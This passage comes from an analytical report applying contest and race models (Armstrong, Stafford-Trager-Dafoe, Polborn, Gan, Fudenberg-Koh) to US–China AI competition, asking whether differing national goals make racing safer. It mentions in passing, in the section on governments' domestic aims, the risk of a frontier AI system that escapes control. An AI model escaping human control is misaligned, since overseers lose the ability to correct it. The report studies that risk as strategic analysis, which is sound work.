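In the basic game, one side's effort doesn't affect what the prize is worth to the other. Betto and Thomas find that when it does, a player with higher costs and a lower valuation sometimes ends up with the larger payoff. So in a race where each side's research changes what winning is worth to the other, the country that cares less about winning might not be the weaker competitor.

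### Two prizes instead of one

A country that cares less about the frontier may care more about something else. Xu and Chan describe China this way, and a model can represent it by adding a second prize, for diffusion (derived here). Suppose each prize has its own lottery contest. Country 1 values the frontier at v and diffusion at 1 − v, while country 2 values diffusion at v and the frontier at 1 − v. If v is 0.5, the countries have the same preferences. If v is 0.8, each values its favourite prize four times as much as the other.

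The two valuations of each prize add up to 1, so the earlier formula gives a total effort of v(1 − v) in each contest and 2v(1 − v) across both.

| v | Country 1's effort for the frontier | Country 2's effort for the frontier | Total effort for both prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
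| 1 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

When v is 1, each country can win the only prize it wants with almost no effort, because the other doesn't compete for it. Even at a v of 0.8, each wins its favourite prize 80 percent of the time, and its expected payoff net of effort is 0.52, compared with 0.25 when tastes match. This is the most favourable case for the different-lanes argument, since neither country has to give up anything it values highly.

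In an all-pay auction for each prize, the effect is larger. Expected total effort is (1 − v)/v, which falls from 1 when tastes match to 0.25 when v is 0.8.

But the country that wants the frontier may not slow down. In the lottery contest, its effort for the frontier rises at first as tastes diverge, because it cares more about that prize and its rival still competes for it somewhat. Its effort falls below the starting level of 0.125 only when v exceeds about 0.81. Until then, the entire reduction in the frontier race comes from the country that prefers diffusion.

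The example also assumes that a country that values one prize more must value the other less. If each country instead valued its favourite at 0.8 and the other prize at 0.5, total effort would be 0.62, more than when both valued each prize at 0.5. China could value diffusion highly without valuing the frontier any less, and then its separate aim would only add a second contest.

Game theorists also use Colonel Blotto games to study rivals that divide limited resources among several battlefields. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) explain in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* that each battlefield has its own prize, but each rival's budget connects them, because resources sent to one are unavailable for the rest. Sheehan's point about chips has the same logic.

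A fixed budget can cancel the benefit of different goals. Suppose each country has one unit of resources, which it can use only in the two lottery contests. In equilibrium (also derived here), each country puts a share v into its favourite contest and 1 − v into the other, so total effort in the frontier contest is always 1. When v rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the country that wants the frontier raises its effort there from 0.5 to 0.8, and its rival's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Different goals reduce total effort only if the countries would rather use some of their resources for something else.

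Fan and colleagues' own model is closer to one of linked prizes. Two rivals compete in several fields at once for a reward that depends on their overall record, so success in one field changes the value of winning another. If the reward goes to whoever wins the most fields and each field is decisive enough, a rival with much higher costs may no longer expect a large enough reward to justify its effort. But it can't withdraw for good, because the stronger side would then reduce its own effort.

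### What happens to the effort saved

Even when total effort falls, the resources saved may not go to safety. A government or company that races less could spend the money on customers, or on something unrelated to AI. The hopeful view would then depend on some other reason why slower development would be safer.

In Gan's model, the share of computing power for safety is fixed, and anything saved on capability research goes to customers. Removing the contest for the prize still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. The labs then put only 0.33 percent of their computing power into capability research, and development takes 55 months, so safety researchers have three times as long to work before the most capable systems arrive.

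In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But waiting also prolongs the danger from systems that already exist, so slower development would be more dangerous if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time. Whether it is safer therefore depends on steady progress in safety research. Gan is fairly generous about this, assuming that half of the usual learning would take place even if labs set aside no computing power for it.

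Different goals would also rarely end the race. When Gan only halves the prize's share of what the labs have at stake, they still put about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and that result assumes every lab cares less about the prize. If China were uninterested in the frontier, the situation would be closer to Gan's case in which one lab slows down on its own and the others slow down only partly.

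Aiming for diffusion could also make the race safer by encouraging openness. Chan notes that Chinese companies give their models away to win users, then sell services around them. In Gan's model, complete openness would remove the incentive to race. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each lab would have to take into account all the danger its research added. The labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule.

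If only Chinese companies published their work, it wouldn't have this effect, since American labs could use that work and still keep their own advances private. Gan also points out that delays in publishing restore part of the head start. Gan's analysis leaves out foreign rivals.

There is some reason to expect governments with different aims to spend more on safety. Sheehan thinks China and the United States could each regulate AI because they find its risks unacceptable at home, and could share what they learn without having to trust each other. Kulacki reports that Chinese leaders worry about social and political disruption from AI and are open to sharing what they have learned about governing it. But protections against domestic harms may do little about a frontier system that escapes control. Rapley expects China to tell a worried United States that it is welcome to slow its own laboratories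 while China continues at its own pace.

If China isn't competing for the frontier, the United States would give up less by slowing down than its leaders think, and it might not need China's agreement first. But Chan describes a race among American labs to reach AGI, and that race would continue whatever China wanted.

The formula from Díaz-García and colleagues shows how this could work in a lottery contest with two American labs and one Chinese lab (calculations by this report). If all three value the frontier at 10, each makes an effort of 2.22, for a total of 6.67. If the Chinese lab values it at only 5, it can't expect to gain by competing and stays out. Total effort falls to 5, but each American lab's effort rises slightly to 2.5.

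## The view that different goals make the race more dangerous

The argument that different goals make the race safer is largely that two countries together usually spend less on speed when one of them cares less about winning. But in several models, the danger depends on the choices of a single country, usually the one that minds losing most. Having a rival that cares less then does little to reduce the danger, while a rival that cares more can push a cautious country to race harder too. The danger is greatest if the country that minds losing most is also behind.

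### Whose fear of losing matters

Armstrong and colleagues gave all their teams the same enmity. Giving each team its own requires only one change to the earlier calculation, which is to replace the shared enmity with the laggard's, e2 (derived here). With a lead of D, the laggard stays behind as long as the leader's safety, s, satisfies

s ≤ D/e2.

This condition doesn't depend on the leader's own enmity. Because it is ahead, the leader can always win with more safety than the laggard would have, so it prefers to win however little it would mind losing. Only the laggard's fear of losing limits the leader's precautions.

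Suppose the lead is 0.2. If both sides have an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.33. It rises to 0.5 if the laggard's enmity is 0.4 and falls to 0.25 if the laggard's enmity is 0.8. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect these figures.

D/e2 is the safety level in only the safest of several equilibria. If the laggard takes no precautions, the leader can't raise its safety above 0.2 without losing the race, and neither side gains by changing its choice. Every level between 0.2 and D/e2 can also be an equilibrium. Safety can therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 if the laggard's enmity is 0.4, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 if its enmity is 0.8.

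Unequal enmity can slightly raise the leader's average safety. If one country has an enmity of 0.8, the other has 0.4, and each is equally likely to be behind, the leader's safety averages 0.375, compared with 0.33 if both had 0.6. Unequal enmity is harmful only when the more hostile country is behind.

The order of moves can reverse even that result. The table shows the winner's safety when both sides choose at the same time and when the leader must first make a public, permanent commitment. These figures are also derived here, with a lead of 0.2.

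| Leader's enmity | Laggard's enmity | Both choose at once | Leader commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the leader could stay ahead by committing to a safety of 0.25, for an expected payoff of 0.25. It could instead commit to every precaution and let the laggard pass. The laggard would then need to lower its safety only to just below 0.8 to win. Because the leader values a rival's safe victory at 0.6, its expected payoff would be 0.48, so it prefers to give way. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 20 percent. A leader as hostile as the laggard would expect only 0.16 from giving way, so it would stay ahead.

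Giving way works only if the leader can't reverse the decision. If it could, it would wait for the laggard to choose a safety level of 0.8, then relax its own precautions very slightly and win. The laggard would foresee this and cut its safety further, and the two would end up near 0.25 again. Few governments would give up a lead in AI for safety, and few could convince a rival that they had done so permanently.

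If the laggard has to commit first, the race is completely safe. Whatever safety level the laggard chooses, the leader can choose one just under 0.2 higher and still win. Since the laggard can't win, its best option is to take nearly every precaution, so that the leader can do the same and still win.

### Why a capable laggard gambles

A laggard in that model knows whether cutting corners will put it ahead, but real laggards usually have to decide without knowing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states in which each learns more about a technology over time and decides when to use it.

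Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up. It can wait, or deploy the technology to try to gain a decisive advantage. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, at level 2, a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster is worth −1. Because e is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

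A simplified example, derived here using risk levels from one of their illustrations, shows why a laggard might deploy anyway. Suppose a laggard that waits is sure to lose. If it deploys now, it has a 9 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The other 80 percent of the time, it loses without causing a disaster.

Even with the same technology and odds, the laggard's choice can change with how much it fears losing. With an enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth −0.8. Deploying is worth −0.75, of which −0.11 comes from the risk of disaster and −0.64 from the cases where the laggard fails and loses, so the laggard gambles. With an enmity of 0.4, waiting is worth −0.4 and deploying −0.43, so the laggard waits.

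The laggard also has to be capable. If its chance of winning were 1 percent instead of 9, deploying would be worth about −0.81, and even the more hostile laggard would wait. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader don't risk being caught cheating, but those only somewhat behind may see cheating as their only chance of winning.

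Catching up can make such a laggard safer. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent. More than half of the attempts that end the race are disasters while the laggard is behind, compared with one in 20 once it has caught up.

If the laggard is less hostile, catching up raises the risk instead, because the laggard waits while it is behind but both states deploy the weaker version once they are level. At very low levels of enmity, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology, and the race carries no risk. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium in each case. Where there are several equilibria, states that fail to coordinate could face a higher risk.

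Stafford and colleagues assume that both states are equally hostile to each other, but the laggard's decision depends only on its own hostility. A leader that didn't mind losing would still have a reason to deploy against a hostile laggard (derived here). If the leader stayed out, the laggard would keep trying until it won or caused a disaster, and disaster would be slightly more likely. By deploying its weaker and better understood version, the leader could end the race first at much lower risk. One hostile state can therefore make both act sooner than the calmer one would like. If a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, the leader would lose this reason to hurry, but Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard would still gamble.

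Some experimental evidence is consistent with the laggard's part in this, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

The model suggests two opposite ways for outsiders to make a race with a hostile laggard safer. They could help the laggard catch up, so that it can compete without gambling, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk, whereas changing the gap between the racers can raise or lower it. Spying also has mixed effects. It could lower the risk by bringing a hostile laggard level with the leader, or raise it by giving a hopeless laggard a chance of winning.

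### When safer technology makes the race riskier

If states hold back mainly because a technology is dangerous, making it somewhat safer can persuade them to use it. Researchers call this risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues work through a case in which enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a level behind the other. The weaker, better understood version of the technology carries a 5 percent chance of disaster each time a state deploys it, and they vary the danger of the most powerful version. The last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, derived here from their rules.

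| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | Neither deploys while one is behind; if level, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if level, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 17% |
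| 6% | Both always deploy the most powerful version | 6% |

A safety breakthrough that cut the danger of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent would more than quadruple the danger of the race. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race more dangerous than it was at 21 percent. But once both states always deploy the most powerful version, any further safety improvement makes the race safer.

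Hostile states reach that point sooner, because they are willing to deploy more dangerous versions. Safety research is therefore more likely to help in a race between bitter enemies than in one between mild rivals, who were already holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to wait until an advance is large before sharing it, or to focus on making a weaker version safe enough to replace the powerful one.

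A milder form of the same effect appears in other models. In Gan's calibration, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace of development. But the labs would respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. At the higher levels of productivity that Gan considers, the faster race cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. The difference is that Gan's labs are already racing hard, while the states with an enmity of 0.3 start out with their most dangerous technology unused.

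### A race in which both sides speed up

A country that is keener to win may make its rival hurry, even when neither country is behind. Economists who study research by competing firms often use a model in which this happens, although in the lottery contest a keener rival discouraged the other country.

In this model each country chooses a pace of research, a, which is the rate at which it is likely to make the breakthrough. Working alone at a pace of 0.5, a country would take two years on average. Research costs a²/2 a year, so doubling the pace quadruples the yearly cost, and both countries keep paying until one of them succeeds. The winner receives its prize, and the loser receives nothing. With no discounting of the future, country 1 expects

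(a1V1 − a1²/2)/(a1 + a2).

The top line is its expected gain per year after costs, and dividing by the combined pace multiplies this by the average length of the race. Country 1 does best with a pace of

√(a2² + 2V1a2) − a2,

and the same formula with the labels exchanged gives country 2's best pace. The table shows the resulting equilibria (derived here).

| Prizes for countries 1 and 2 | Country 1's pace | Country 2's pace | Combined pace | Average length of race in years |
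|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

When only country 1's prize grows, from 1 to 1.5, country 2 speeds up too, although its own prize is worth no more to it than before. A country with no rival would have no reason to hurry, because the prize would still be there later. The faster its rival works, the more likely it is to lose the prize by delaying. A high yearly cost is also easier to accept when the race will soon be over. Each country therefore always speeds up when its rival does, although under the formula its pace never exceeds the value of its own prize.

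The race slows if one country's prize grows by as much as the other's shrinks, as in the third row. But if one prize rises from 1 to 1.5, the other has to fall to about 0.66 to keep the combined pace at 1.33. In the lottery contest, a fall to 0.75 is enough to keep total effort unchanged. The prize in these calculations can also be the gap between coming first and coming second (derived here), so a country speeds up its rival when it comes to dread losing, just as it does when its ambitions grow.

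The model comes from work on patents. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reformulated an earlier model by Glenn Loury, in which firms pay for their research upfront. If there is no discounting and cost rises in proportion to pace, paying upfront turns the race back into the lottery contest (derived here). Whether a keener rival speeds a country up or discourages it can therefore depend on when the country pays for its research. AI companies pay for data centres in advance, but for staff and electricity as they go.

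*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) uses the same rule for costs and lets firms change their pace over time. A larger reward for the winner makes every firm work faster, and a larger reward for imitators makes them work more slowly. Even if imitators gain as much as the winner, firms keep doing research because they can't be sure that anyone else will succeed before time runs out. A country that wanted only to use advanced AI might do some frontier research for the same reason. The firms in the model all value the prize equally, so it doesn't directly test what happens when their valuations differ.

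As Doraszelski (2003) explains, a firm's past research in these models doesn't affect how hard it works now, because the same effort always brings the same chance of success. No firm is ever behind, so the models leave out the discouragement of falling far behind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) points to later models in which firms watch their rivals' progress and laggards become discouraged. The increase in country 2's pace from 0.67 to 0.72 is therefore most plausible when the two sides are close.

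### Why recklessness survives when winning is worth little

Polborn's model explains why fear of catastrophe might not make a country that is keen to win careful, even if a disaster would be far worse than losing.

Suppose that losing is worth 0, winning 10 and a catastrophe −100. The contest is very decisive, with a power of 30 in the formula given earlier. Both countries have set their restrictions so that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and for simplicity, that chance rises in proportion to how much they loosen them.

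If one country loosens its restrictions enough to make its version 1 percent stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 57 percent, an expected gain of roughly 0.7. The chance of catastrophe rises by only 0.1 percentage points, an expected loss of about 0.1. So it goes ahead, and its rival does the same. Neither has a reason to stop until the chance of catastrophe reaches 42 percent. By then each expects to lose about 39, but would have expected to gain 5 if both had taken no risk. A single developer would have taken no risk, because it would have won anyway.

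Polborn gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. The table shows results calculated for this report by applying that formula to countries that value winning differently, with a catastrophe still counting as a loss of 100 for each country.

| What winning is worth to each country | Power of 1 | Power of 3 | Power of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2% | 7% | 42% |
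| 10 and 1 | 2% | 7% | 42% |
| 50 and 10 | 9% | 23% | 75% |
| 50 and 50 | 9% | 23% | 75% |

Making one country almost indifferent to winning does not change the danger (second row). Making one country more eager to win has the same effect as making both more eager. The less eager country matches its rival's level of safety, because being stricter on its own would make nobody safer.

Polborn opens with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending humanity. Compton later decided he could accept a chance of up to about three in a million that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In Polborn's model, a country nearly as cautious as Compton would still match a reckless rival once that rival had made the danger unavoidable.

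The outcomes in the table are also the best available. Removing every restriction is always an equilibrium, because if a rival has done so, no country can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Polborn notes that countries may avoid this outcome if they move in turn, since each can see that those before it have been careful.

Fudenberg and Koh are somewhat more optimistic, because the two firms in their model can stop. Each firm keeps developing its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the danger depends only on the more advanced one. Stopping ends any further risk, while the firms keep earning from what they have built. The firms won't race forever if the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, each can see at once when the other stops, and each trusts the other to act rationally.

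Their firms are identical, but a simple extension (derived here) shows how a difference in goals could matter. Suppose a firm's progress raises its profit by 5 percent a year, and the danger from continued development starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. Both firms stop after five years, when the danger equals the yearly gain in profit. If progress were worth 10 percent a year to one of them, it would continue until year 10 even if the other stopped. The other would also keep developing, because it would face the danger either way. As in Polborn's model, the more eager side determines how far both go.

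A country may not know how much its rival wants to win. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect each other of being a type that never stops racing. In one case, both firms would stop immediately if they could trust each other. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, either stopping at once or racing to disaster can be an equilibrium, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A government that says it wants to dominate the technology could therefore do harm even if it would in fact stop, because it gives its rival more reason to suspect that it never will.

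Faster news of a rival's decision doesn't always help. At moderate levels of trust, it may give each firm an incentive to wait for the other to stop first, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when news travels even faster.

### If the country that cares less is behind

Supporters of the hopeful view can reply that most of these models also show a gain from different goals, provided the right country is behind. In the extended version of the model from Armstrong and colleagues, lowering the laggard's enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 percent in the safest equilibrium. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In the research race, lowering one country's prize from 1 to 0.5 slows both countries and makes the race about 40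 percent longer, which gives safety researchers more time if they can use it.

Polborn's model is the main exception, and it depends partly on the assumption that loosening restrictions costs no money. If a stronger version costs more, as a larger AI system does, a country that cares much less about winning may settle for a weaker one. The keener country would then gain less by loosening its own restrictions further. At a power of 3, if its rival's version were only 80 percent as strong, making its own version 1 percent stronger would improve its chance of winning by about a tenth less than if the two versions were equally strong (derived here). This would make the race a little safer, but the keener country's choice would still determine the level of danger.

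The reply is strongest if the United States is ahead at the frontier and China is mainly interested in putting AI to use. But a country's ambitions may be a poor guide to its fears. China might not want to build AGI first and still find American control of it intolerable. It would then have a small frontier prize to gain but high enmity. If it thought an American victory was close and it had some chance of preventing one, it would behave like the dangerous laggard.

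The benefit could also disappear if the two countries changed places. If the United States minded losing much more than China did, the race would be fairly safe while the United States led. If China then moved slightly ahead, perhaps without having aimed for the frontier, the country that feared losing more would be behind. With an enmity of 0.8 for the United States and 0.4 for China, and a lead of 0.2 in either direction, that change alone would halve the winner's safety, from 0.5 to 0.25.

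## The view that a difference in goals cannot be relied on

Different goals can make a race less intense only if each country can reach its own goal without also having to beat its rival to the rival's goal. The goals must also last, and each country must know what its rival wants. Some people doubt that these conditions hold, because they think the country that leads in capability will lead in everything else too. If they are right, a country that only wants its AI to be widely used must still compete to build the most capable AI.

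### Why a lead might decide everything

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the most capable humans, to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's suffered 292 deaths and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large a military advantage, and might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough.

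The economic half of Aschenbrenner's argument matters more for countries with different goals. He thinks the leader's economy would leave the others far behind within a decade, because the same AI systems would also run laboratories and factories. If he is right, a country that cared only about productivity or exports would fall behind on those too if it came second in developing the most advanced AI.

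Aschenbrenner also sees a lead as time to work on safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point to check its systems, while a country two months ahead would not have time to do so. He doubts that a treaty could replace the lead, because whoever broke the treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks AI companies to slow down but still wants the United States to keep its lead. He proposes independent evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. Chinese projects that got ahead would run the risks that American companies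 are trying to prevent, and if they avoided a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop but asks what it would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories and trained soldiers. Asia Society notes that the American military can take over a year to approve a new model for secret work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, instead expects a government to field a new military capability within weeks. If approval takes a year, a four-month lead will be gone before anyone can use it.

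### When the frontier brings users with it

A lead can spoil the benefit of different goals without deciding everything. In the earlier example, each country valued its favourite prize at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. Total effort for the frontier was 0.16, compared with 0.25 when both countries valued the two prizes equally. A modified version, derived here, also gives the frontier winner half of the diffusion prize and leaves the other half to a separate contest.

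Winning the frontier is now worth 0.8 + 0.1, or 0.9, to the country that prefers the frontier. To the country that prefers diffusion, it is worth 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6. Total effort for the frontier is

0.9 × 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.36.

If both countries had the same goals, winning the frontier would be worth 0.75 to each, and total effort would be 0.375. Different goals therefore reduce effort by only 4 percent, compared with 36 percent without the link. The country that prefers diffusion raises its effort for the frontier from 0.032 to 0.144 because it wants the users who come with the strongest model, although it cares no more about having that model than before.

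The table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the link.

| Share of the diffusion prize that goes to the frontier winner | Frontier effort, different goals | Frontier effort, same goals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.25 | 36% |
| A tenth | 0.21 | 0.28 | 24% |
| A quarter | 0.27 | 0.31 | 13% |
| Half | 0.36 | 0.38 | 4% |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Once the share passes about a fifth, two countries with different goals put more effort into the frontier than two countries with the same goals would if there were no link.

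The result is more encouraging if the faster country always wins, as in an all-pay auction. If half the diffusion prize goes to the frontier winner, different goals lower expected frontier effort from 0.75 to 0.5, a reduction of a third. If none of it did, the reduction would be three-quarters. But if the frontier winner takes the whole diffusion prize, as Aschenbrenner's argument implies, both countries value the frontier equally, and different goals no longer reduce effort in either kind of contest.

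The direction of the link also matters. Suppose the country that wins the diffusion contest gains so much money and data from its users that it also takes half of the frontier prize. Effort in the separate frontier contest then falls to 0.08, while effort for diffusion rises to 0.36. The two countries would compete hard for customers, and whether that is safer depends on how they try to win those customers.

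### Do the best models win the users?

Anthropic calls model capability a primary driver of adoption at home and abroad, and considers it the most important part of the competition. But it concedes that China could overcome a capability deficit by putting slightly weaker AI to work faster and selling it cheaply around the world.

A company in the lead has little time to win users if others soon catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on some skills, including six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Britain's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber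 capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These averages may make the open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably more reliable, because developers can train a model to do well on a public test. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In the furniture test, the best scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so at a steady pace a seven-month lag would equal about 36 percentage points.

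The lag of open models isn't quite the same as China's lag. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which would make China look further behind than it is. Asia Society estimates the gap between the two countries at two to three months, while Anthropic estimates at least several months.

Users don't always want the strongest model. According to Asia Society, Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 performed within a few percent of the leading American models and cost about a tenth as much. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

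However, developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and a download may not lead to lasting use. Anthropic points out that businesses adopt Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones, and that investors doubt the open models can earn much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work when it drew wide attention in January 2025, but they find that newer open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

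A lead therefore seems to bring in revenue from the most demanding work, while low prices and openness attract many other users. So a lead helps more in winning the diffusion prize if the prize means revenue than if it means the number of people and firms using a country's AI. The advantage may shrink for any particular task once open models can do it well enough, but stronger models also keep making new tasks possible.

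Computing power also links the prizes. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A country can use that power to develop stronger models or to run existing ones for customers and soldiers. Chips it buys to run AI in factories and hospitals could therefore later help it compete at the frontier, even if a frontier lead brought it no users.

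### Goals that change

Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to "wake up" to AGI once AI starts to automate programmers and AI companies become enormously valuable. He compares China with Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than America and by stealing American research.

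China may want to compete before it has the computing power to do so. In 2024, Aschenbrenner judged that Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for their price. But Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power is just 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

In the lottery contest, a shortage would reduce the effect of a change in goals (derived here). Suppose America values the frontier at 10 and China values it at 5, and each unit of effort costs China twice as much as it costs America. Total effort is then 2. If China comes to value the frontier at 10, total effort rises to 3.33. It reaches 5 only if China's costs also fall to America's level. However, American companies have to plan data centres well ahead, so they might build for the rival they expect.

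Predictions about how governments will handle AI have a poor record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, didn't fit his expectation that security would tighten.

A country could also become more cautious. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, but in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Singer thinks this position may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

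One country's actions can also change the other's goals. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China would then be more hostile, whatever its ambitions. If America took advantage of China's lack of interest in the frontier to pull far ahead, China could become interested in it.

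### What rivals know about each other

Even a lasting difference in goals won't reassure a state that doesn't know about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a related problem, what states know about each other's capabilities. They add luck to the model from Armstrong and colleagues, so the state with the higher score doesn't always win. They then compare the same three cases, in which states know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

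A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which each knows its own. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on decisiveness. As in the earlier model, public knowledge lets states that are far apart in capability relax but makes those that are close cut corners. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and gamble.

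If luck plays a large part in the race, a state gains little by cutting corners, and two evenly matched states that can see each other become much safer. Public knowledge is then better than private knowledge. Private knowledge can be better only if a tiny advantage settles the race, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with past races. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. But in the "missile gap" described earlier, secrecy made matters worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not a test of it.

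They also find that races become more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Suppose the two count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and states know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Because its own precautions now protect it less, each state chooses at most half the safety it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless that level was already capped at complete safety.

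The model doesn't cover uncertainty about what a rival wants from winning, but the effects are similar in the simpler contests (derived here). Suppose a country values the frontier at 10 and thinks its rival is equally likely to value it at 10 or 5. In the lottery contest, the country's effort is 2.33, between the 2.5 it would make if it knew the rival's value was 10 and the 2.22 if it knew the value was 5. In an all-pay auction, its average effort is about 3.1, compared with 5 and 2.5 in those two cases. Uncertainty about a rival's goals is therefore less harmful than knowing that the rival values the frontier just as highly.

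A larger difficulty is that a country can gain by understating how much it values the frontier, so its rival can't rely on what it announces. Suppose two countries each value the frontier at 10, and one convinces the other that its own value is only 5. In the lottery contest, its expected payoff rises from 2.5 to 2.79 because the rival competes less hard. In the all-pay auction, it rises from 0 to 5. Claims of modest goals therefore deserve the least trust in highly decisive races, where a real difference in goals would help most.

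Some countries instead bluff by overstating their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Nikita Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He meant to discourage the Americans, but the boast had the opposite effect.

### The race against a German bomb

The American atomic bomb project shows how long a country can race against a rival that has changed course. Early in the Second World War, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. Estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had taken up about 0.4 percent of America's GDP.

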